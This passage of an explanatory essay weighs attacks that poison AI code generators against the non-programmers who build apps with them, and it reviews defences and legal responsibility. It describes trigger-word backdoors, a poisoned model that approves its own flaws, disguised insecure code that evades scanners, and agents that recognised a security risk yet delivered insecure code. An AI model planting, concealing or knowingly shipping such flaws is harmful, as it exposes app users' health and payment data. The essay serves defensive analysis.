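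But Herley also warns against confusing access with money. Criminals sold bank passwords for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account because banks can reverse fraudulent transfers. Those who broke into personal computers could sell access for about $100 to $180 per thousand machines in developed countries. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million. These figures are old, but turning stolen access into money is still difficult.

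An example shows how much the answer depends on f and v. At the earlier rough estimate of 136,000 new live Lovable applications a week, N is about 7 million a year. We treat all the builders as non-programmers and use the 0.252 from above. We also assume that the flaw appears in half of the applications that contain the trigger, that the attacker exploits half of the surviving flaws, and that each exploited application earns the attacker $10.

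- If one application in a thousand contains the trigger, the attacker earns about $4,500 a year before costs.
- If every application contains it, the attacker earns about $4.5 million.
- If every application contains it but access sells for only 15 cents, in line with the old price for a hijacked computer, the attacker earns about $67,000.

These are not forecasts, but they suggest that a narrow trigger aimed at low-value sites would barely be profitable, even with no review. To make a profit, an attacker would need either a broad trigger, which someone is more likely to discover, or unusually valuable applications to target.

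Attackers can profit from some planted code without reselling access. In the ChatGPT case described earlier, the generated program sent a cryptocurrency wallet's key to a scammer, who didn't have to find the victim, break in or find a buyer for stolen data. Applications that handle payments could offer a similar opportunity.

The attacker's earnings are also a poor measure of the harm. A list of people's injuries may sell for almost nothing and still matter a great deal to the people on it. Florêncio and Herley limit their model to attackers who want money and don't know their victims. A government looking for a particular person's medical details, or someone who wants to embarrass a clinic, succeeds as soon as the data is exposed. For these attackers, v is the value they place on the information, so a low market price doesn't deter them.

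An attacker might also target the app builder's own machines. The fixed command in Hu and colleagues' experiment told the agent's computer to download a script from the attacker's address and run it. The attacker could replace that script at any time without changing the model again. If an app builder's agent ran such a command on the builder's systems, the attacker's gain would depend on what those systems could reach, which might be far more than one booking site. The customer's ability to read code would hardly matter, because the command would run before anyone saw the finished application. The important check would be how tightly the harness restricts the agent.

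### Secrecy

Anyone can look for an open database. Palmer and the Palantir engineer independently found Linkable's fault, or one very like it on other Lovable sites, and both Wiz and O'Reilly found Moltbook's. Criminals would likewise find the same databases as one another. Florêncio and Herley show that when an attack is certain to work on a vulnerable victim, every attacker who tries it gets into the same accounts, so each one's expected share shrinks. *Small World*, a study of attackers who hit the same victims, concludes that several attackers together always extract less than one would alone, and that the problem gets worse as victims become scarcer.

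If only the attacker who planted a flaw knows about it, they don't have to compete with others to exploit it, so it could be worth more to them than an equally serious accidental flaw. This applies only if the flaw is unusual. Other people's scripts can find a planted open database table as easily as an accidental one, so planting it gives the attacker no exclusive access.

The attacker still has to find the applications that contain the secret flaw, however, because poisoning a model doesn't reveal which applications it has built. Herley's analysis of how attackers choose targets illustrates the difficulty. Suppose one site in 10,000 is vulnerable and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to make a profit. The attacker then needs a visible feature that is at least 500 times as common among vulnerable sites as among the rest.

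App builders make affected apps easier to find. Deng and colleagues identified Lovable projects partly by a tag in the page's code that names Lovable as the author. If the trigger is a word such as "clinic", it will probably be on the page too. Automated attempts also take little effort, so an attacker who can tolerate 1,000 failures per success needs a much weaker clue.

An attacker who uses the flaw risks revealing it. Herley notes that attacks on large numbers of people are hard to hide and attract both defenders and competitors. A poisoner who robbed thousands of sites in a week would probably alert the app builder, while one who robbed a few at a time would leave more time to fix the flaw.

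### Slow repair and cheaper attacks

Non-programmers are likely to be slow to repair flaws they can't see. Deng and colleagues argue that non-programmers' lack of expertise lets flaws persist. In about 85% of the projects Deng and colleagues collected, the first and last saved changes were no more than 90 days apart. Some of those projects were probably still new, but the figure fits a pattern of building an application quickly and then leaving it alone.

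If exploitation and repair both happen at random at a steady rate, the chance that exploitation comes first has a simple form:

x = average time to repair ÷ (average time to repair + average time to exploit)

If an attacker takes 12 months on average to reach a given flaw, a professional team takes 3 months to repair it, and a non-programmer takes 36, then x is 0.2 for the team and 0.75 for the non-programmer, a ratio of 3.75. With these invented but plausible times, slow repair adds more to the attacker's gain than the lack of checks before release.

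Faster attacks shrink the ratio between the two groups. If the attacker reaches each flaw in one month instead of 12, x rises to 0.75 for the team and 0.97 for the non-programmer, a ratio of 1.3. Fixing flaws within a few months protects a team only against attackers who take longer than that.

Attacks seem to be getting faster. On November 3, 2026, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that AI now lets attackers find and exploit long-tolerated vulnerabilities on a vast scale. Experts had not yet seen exploitation rise as much as the number of vulnerabilities being discovered (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Attackers were lowering their costs by combining automated hacking tools with cheap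 open models or illegally resold access to other models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

Easier attacks make a planted flaw more profitable to exploit, since an attacker can try thousands of small sites that were not worth the effort before. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals. But the same AI tools work just as well on accidental flaws, and the agency said in November that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting were new. An attacker with these tools can start on databases that are already open, while a poisoner has to wait for an AI company to collect the documents, train a model and release it, and for people to build with it. For now, easier attacks probably increase the gain from scanning more than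 the gain from poisoning. That could change if app builders fix most of the accidental flaws and the remaining ones are harder to find without knowing where to look.

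## What can stand in for the missing reviewer

A competent reviewer of the physiotherapist's booking site would work out who can read the injury notes, then ask whether the physiotherapist wants those people to have access. Software can do much of the first task, but it can't supply what the physiotherapist wants, which nobody has written down. Jha and colleagues surveyed 142 studies and found that most proposed defenses depend on a model's judgment and deal with isolated threats. Of the possible substitutes for a reviewer, safe defaults depend on judgment the least.

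### Defaults

A default applies when neither the user nor the agent makes a choice. If tables start closed, a forgotten access rule leaves the calendar empty, which the physiotherapist will notice. Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page by a company that sells such monitoring, confirms that new Supabase tables have started closed since October 30, 2026, the date Supabase had set for existing projects.

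A closed default can't stop a poisoned model from writing the command that opens a table, but that command is at least visible in the code. Under the old default, an attacker could have poisoned the model to leave out the command that closes the table, which is harder to spot.

Publishing an application privately, so that only people the owner invites can open it, would probably have prevented many of the exposures of internal business tools that Red Access found. This doesn't help a booking site, which strangers have to be able to visit.

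Keeping secret keys on the server stops visitors from copying them out of the browser, as long as the platform also keeps the source code private. *Lovable BOLA Exposure, What to Rotate Before You Wait for a Bulletin* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that in April 2026, free Lovable accounts could read other users' source code and database credentials on projects created before about November 2025. Lovable denied that this was a breach. Even customers who read code well could not have checked the platform's own access control.

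These improvements mostly reach new tables and new projects, so people who built something quickly and then left it alone get the least benefit.

There is little evidence on whether the changes have worked. The best comes from Crissy Field, the Hamburg security firm that produced the November 2026 count of 159,041 Lovable projects. According to KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026), a German news article, the firm found the projects in web archive data from December 2025 to September 2026 and examined the 34,545 that used Supabase. Of these, 24,664 sent database records to visitors who had not logged in, and 7,403 of those sent records containing email addresses.

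Not all readable data is a leak, since a shop has to send its prices to strangers and some of the email addresses are surely contact details that the owners wanted to publish. The roughly 4,000 projects that leaked private data were 2.5% of all those the firm found, but nearly 12% of those it examined. In March 2025, Palmer's scan had found inadequate rules on 10.3% of showcase sites. The two studies counted different things, so the true rate could have risen or fallen between them, but there is no sign that Lovable's scans, which began in April 2025, made the problem rare.

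Abbi Labs also cites a count that the security company UpGuard published in September 2026. UpGuard checked about 300,000 websites that use Supabase and found 16,326 databases (about 5% of the sites) with tables anyone could read. Of those databases, 9,104 (about 3% of the sites) held personal data. UpGuard asked each site only for a table called `users`, so it could have missed an open `bookings` table. The count also presumably includes many sites built by programmers. Both counts came before October 30, so neither measures the effect of Supabase's closed default on existing projects. No comparable before-and-after figures seem to exist for Replit or Base44.

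### Scanners

A scanner can read the database's rules or try out what they do. Here are four possible conditions for reading the `bookings` table:

```sql
using (true)                                        -- everyone
using (auth.uid() is not null)                      -- any signed-in client
using (auth.uid() = user_id or auth.uid() is null)  -- the owner and any stranger
using (auth.uid() = user_id)                        -- the owner only
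```

Only the last one is right. The table shows which kinds of check would raise an alarm about each.

| Who can read a booking | Is there a rule? | Does the rule just say `true`? | Can a signed-out stranger read it? | Can another client read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Passes | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Any signed-in client | Passes | Passes | Passes | Alarm |
| The owner and any stranger | Passes | Passes | Alarm | Passes |
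| The owner only | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A scanner that only checks whether a rule exists would pass all four. Palmer says that Lovable's first scanner, from April 2025, did exactly this and gave users "a false sense of security". He worked for a competitor and doesn't describe running the scanner on test cases, so the claim rests on his word. It is plausible, though, because such a scanner would have missed the flaw he found on Linkable a month later, when the site restricted signed-in users but let signed-out strangers read everything.

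Testing the rules is more reliable than reading them, and it can be quick. A free check from Abbi Labs takes about 30 seconds to find the public key in a site's code and test whether that key can read the site's tables. Without an account, though, such a check can't show whether one client can read another's bookings. An app builder that runs the sign-in system could create two test clients and check this every time someone publishes.

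These tests catch an open table whether the model opened it by accident or because of poisoning. But a careful attacker would plant a rule that admits the owner and one particular email address. Tests that pose as a stranger or an invented client would miss it, although a person reading the rule would probably wonder whose address it was.

Scanners can also produce more alarms than a non-programmer can handle. Waseem and colleagues ran one AI-based scanner on seven early prototypes, the largest with about 6,000 lines of code. It reported 970 issues, about 139 per prototype, and rated 801 of them high severity. Waseem and colleagues don't say how many were real, but Deng and colleagues confirmed an average of 2.13 vulnerabilities in applications of up to 5,000 lines. A programmer could sort through such a list, but the physiotherapist can only ignore it or tell the agent to fix everything,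 which might break something that worked.

A scanner can't determine which tables the physiotherapist meant to be public, but the platform could prompt the physiotherapist to specify. In September 2026, Lovable bought a company called Sutro, aiming to make software understandable to the people who build it. If this leads to questions such as "Strangers can read your clients' injury notes. Is that what you want?", a non-programmer could review who has access to the data, which requires no programming.

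The question would have to come from a test of the database, because the model that wrote the site could repeat its own mistake if it described the site from memory. A short question would probably also work better than a full explanation, since the marketing and sales staff in Virk and Liu's study often overlooked missing steps even when the explanation was accurate.

### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer reads the code, as a human reviewer would. The best measurements on whole applications come from the 200-application audit by Deng and colleagues. They audited each application four times, using two agents with two sets of security instructions each. The agents were Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, and GitHub Copilot, running OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

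After merging duplicates and removing flaws that AI had not introduced, the researchers had 2,125 possible vulnerabilities. Another agent then checked whether an outsider's input could reach the faulty code and tried a harmless version of the attack on the live site. This left 1,287 candidates, of which the human reviewers confirmed 1,186. The unconfirmed share was therefore 44% before the agent's checks and 8% afterward. That is a large improvement for a non-programmer, who can't tell real alarms from false ones. The agent may have thrown out some real vulnerabilities, although the blind review of 20 applications found nothing that the whole process had missed.

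The method's 95.7% score on the practice application Juice Shop may overstate how well it would do on new applications, because Juice Shop's flaws and their solutions are widely published online and the models could have memorized some of them. Deng and colleagues reduced this problem, but didn't remove it, by including some flaws that became public after the models' training data ended.

The audit was also far more thorough than a typical scan, using 2.85 billion tokens in total, or about 14 million per application. It took nearly 40 minutes of computing time per application, compared with seconds for Lovable's basic scan. Auditing every new live Lovable application this way, an estimated 136,000 a week, would take about 1.9 trillion tokens a week. A platform could start with applications that store health or payment data.

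AI reviewers can also catch planted flaws, even disguised ones. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested models on 300 pieces of vulnerable code, half disguised to get past pattern-based scanners and half to get past GPT-4 as well. Without a hint, GPT-4 found 12% of the flaws in the half designed to fool it, while GPT-5 mini found 94.7% and GPT-5.4 found 88.7%. When given the name of the flaw, GPT-5 mini found 98% and GPT-5.4 found 100%.

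Every sample in that test was vulnerable, so a reviewer that flagged everything would also have scored 100%. The results don't show how often these models would flag safe code. An attacker could also design new disguises against current reviewers, just as the ones in the test were designed against GPT-4. Platforms can respond by rescanning old applications whenever a better reviewer comes out, since it may catch vulnerabilities that earlier ones missed.

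### When the writer also reviews

If the same model writes and reviews the code, it may make the same mistake twice. Suppose that two reviewers each miss a share *m* of the flaws and that ρ is the correlation between their misses. Then:

Share that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 30% of flaws and their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), 9% of flaws get past both. At ρ = 0.5, 19.5% do. At ρ = 1, 30% do, and the second reviewer adds nothing. A model that wrote a flaw because it didn't know the security rule will probably miss the flaw in review too.

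But many flaws don't come from a lack of knowledge. In 90 of the flawed runs in Deng and colleagues' replays, the agent recognized the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway. A separate review by the same model, tasked only with finding security problems, could catch such flaws. Adding "review your changes" to the original request made little difference in those replays.

Using the same model to review the code is riskier when an attacker has poisoned it. If the trigger is "clinic", the word is still in the project when the review begins, and the attacker could have taught the model to approve the flawed code as well as to write it. A model from another company would help, as long as the attacker hasn't poisoned both. But companies train on much of the same public material. The scam addresses that Chen and colleagues found turned up in models from three companies.

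### Measures against poisoning

Scanners and reviewers check the finished application. A defender can also try to keep the model from being poisoned or check it for signs of poisoning.

The model's maker could clean the training data with a scanner that removes insecure code. This would remove some innocent bad examples along with the poison, so it might reduce accidental flaws too. But a pattern-based scanner searches for how a flaw is written, and the same flaw can be written in many ways. Each of these requests switches off the check of a server's identity:

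```python
requests.get(url, verify=False)

requests.get(url, verify=bool(0))

flag = len("")
requests.get(url, verify=flag)
```

A scanner looking for `verify=False` finds only the first of the three. The scanner's maker could add the other two to its list, but an attacker can keep inventing more. A broader rule that removed every file where `verify` is anything but `True` would also remove safe code, because programmers use that setting to name a file of trusted certificates. CodeBreaker's disguised code got past five widely used scanners, including CodeQL. Some poison contains no insecure code, and the most effective documents in Hu and colleagues' experiments were ordinary prose.

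An app-building platform can't clean another company's training data, but it could send each request to two models and compare the results. Because the comparison would use the customer's own request, it would include a trigger such as "clinic" that tests before release might never include. Two models will write a booking site differently, so comparing their code would produce constant false alarms. The platform would have to compare what each site allows, such as whether strangers can read bookings. If both models accidentally allowed that, the comparison would miss it. Using two models would also roughly double the cost of writing the code, and published tests of the idea on whole applications are hard to find.

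Yan and colleagues developed a way to scan the model itself, called CodeScan. (The same researcher, Shenao Yan, led the work on CodeBreaker.) It relies on the fact that a model that has learned a planted piece of code will often finish it once it has the first word, even without the trigger. For each type of flaw, CodeScan works like this:

1. The defender collects 20 ordinary pieces of code and cuts each one off just before the line where the flaw could appear.
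2. CodeScan adds one word or word fragment to the end of all 20, has the model continue them, and repeats this with the next word in a long list.
3. It replaces details such as variable names with placeholders and groups the continuations by their structure.
4. When the same structure keeps coming back, GPT-5 mini checks whether it contains the flaw. If so, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned.

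Code has to be compared by structure because poisoned code can vary in its details and harmless code can be very repetitive. Given the word `month`, for example, many models write out the same list of months every time. An earlier method, which looked for repeated text, wrongly flagged 70% of clean models.

The researchers tested CodeScan on 117 models. Of these, 111 had about 7 billion parameters, with 84 poisoned and 27 clean. CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models, though in three cases it identified the wrong code as the planted flaw. It also flagged 2 of the 27 clean models, a false alarm rate of 7.41%. With so few clean models, the true rate could be from about 1% to 24%. A scan for one type of flaw took 58 minutes on average. The method also worked on larger models, with up to 34 billion parameters.

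Attackers who know about CodeScan could use less poison, but in the researchers' test, CodeScan found the planted code before the attack had become reliable. The researchers also planted three differently written versions of the same flaw in one model. CodeScan found two of the three, and the variety weakened the attack.

These results are encouraging but come from favorable conditions. In the main tests, poisoned examples made up 1% to 5% of the data in a final round of training, far more than an outsider could hope to place in a large company's pretraining data. The flaws were short pieces of Python, and the defender knew which types to look for. CodeScan also requires control over the first word of the model's code, which not every commercial service allows. And because it looks for code that the model writes, it would probably miss an attack that makes the model leave code out, such as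 the line that switches on row-level security.

CodeScan can't distinguish a deliberately planted flaw from one that a model produces habitually, so it could also flag a model that nobody has tampered with but that often writes `using (true)`. That is a problem for someone investigating an attack, but an app builder choosing a model would want to know about both kinds of flaw.

### Who should be responsible

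Someone has to pay for these measures and take responsibility when they fail. That could be the user who publishes the application, the platform that writes and hosts it, or the company that made the model.

The argument for holding the user responsible is that only the physiotherapist knows what the site is for. The physiotherapist chose to ask clients about their injuries, earns money from the bookings, and could have left that question out. A platform that had to guarantee the security of every application might need to inspect its customers' private data, and might refuse to host anything sensitive. Lovable took this side when it disputed the CVE. But people can't sensibly take responsibility for a choice if nobody tells them they are making one.

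Palmer argues that platforms should make applications secure by default instead of leaving security to users and blaming them when it fails. The platform controls the instructions, templates and default settings, and can improve them for everyone at once. Deng and colleagues' replays support this, since adding security instructions to the harness more than halved the flaws, while using a stronger model made no difference. The main objection is that strict defaults make applications harder to build, so customers may move to a less careful competitor. This risk is a good reason to apply the same requirements to all platforms.

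The model's maker is most clearly responsible for planted flaws, because only the maker can clean the training data or trace a flaw to the document that caused it. One fix to the model could also protect the customers of many platforms. But the maker usually doesn't see the finished application and can't know whether a database table holds opening hours or records of injuries.

It seems fairest to divide responsibility by what each party can know and control. The user should answer for what the site collects and who is supposed to see it, the platform for whether the site enforces this, and the model's maker for what went into the model. By that standard, an open `bookings` table is mostly the platform's failure, unless the platform clearly explained the problem and the physiotherapist published anyway.

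### What European law requires

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places responsibility first on the "controller", the person or organization that decides why and how to use personal data. A physiotherapist with a booking site is a controller, since the exemption for personal and household activities doesn't cover a business. Information about injuries is health data, which gets extra protection.

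Article 32 of the GDPR requires security that fits the risk, taking into account the cost and the available technology. Article 25 requires controllers to ensure that, by default, personal data isn't open to an unlimited number of people without the individual's involvement. An open `bookings` table is almost exactly what that rule forbids. Neither article makes an exception for controllers who can't read code. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a leak alone doesn't prove a controller's security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove it was adequate. The physiotherapist would find that hard to prove without a record of tests or an outside review.

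A platform that stores the clients' data for the physiotherapist is a "processor", and the physiotherapist is the "controller". The processor must secure the data it handles and tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. Controllers may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees. If the physiotherapist connects a separate Supabase account, Supabase would normally be the processor for the database.

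These duties come from handling the data. The GDPR's preamble encourages companies that only make the software to build in data protection, but doesn't require it. An app builder often both makes the software and handles the data, and if its model writes a bad access rule, it isn't obvious whether that is a failure of the processor's security or the controller's. A model maker that sees only the code, and none of the clients' data, probably has no GDPR duties toward those clients.

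The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products that businesses put on the market, along with the remote services those products need to work. Its preamble excludes websites that don't support such a product and leaves cloud services in general to the NIS 2 directive. The physiotherapist's booking site is therefore probably outside the act, and so is an app builder that people use only through a browser. A coding tool that people download would be covered, but its maker would be responsible for the security of the tool, not of everything its customers build with it.

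If the physiotherapist turned the site into a phone app and offered it to other clinics under their own name, they would count as its manufacturer, because the act applies that term to anyone who has a product developed and markets it under their own name. A manufacturer has to assess the product's security risks, release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, give it secure default settings, and test it regularly. It also has to fix vulnerabilities for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning within 24 hours, applies from September 11, 2026, and most of the other duties apply from December 11, 2027.

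For most ordinary products, the act lets manufacturers assess their own compliance without an outside body. A physiotherapist could therefore sign a declaration that an app meets the security requirements without being able to read its code.
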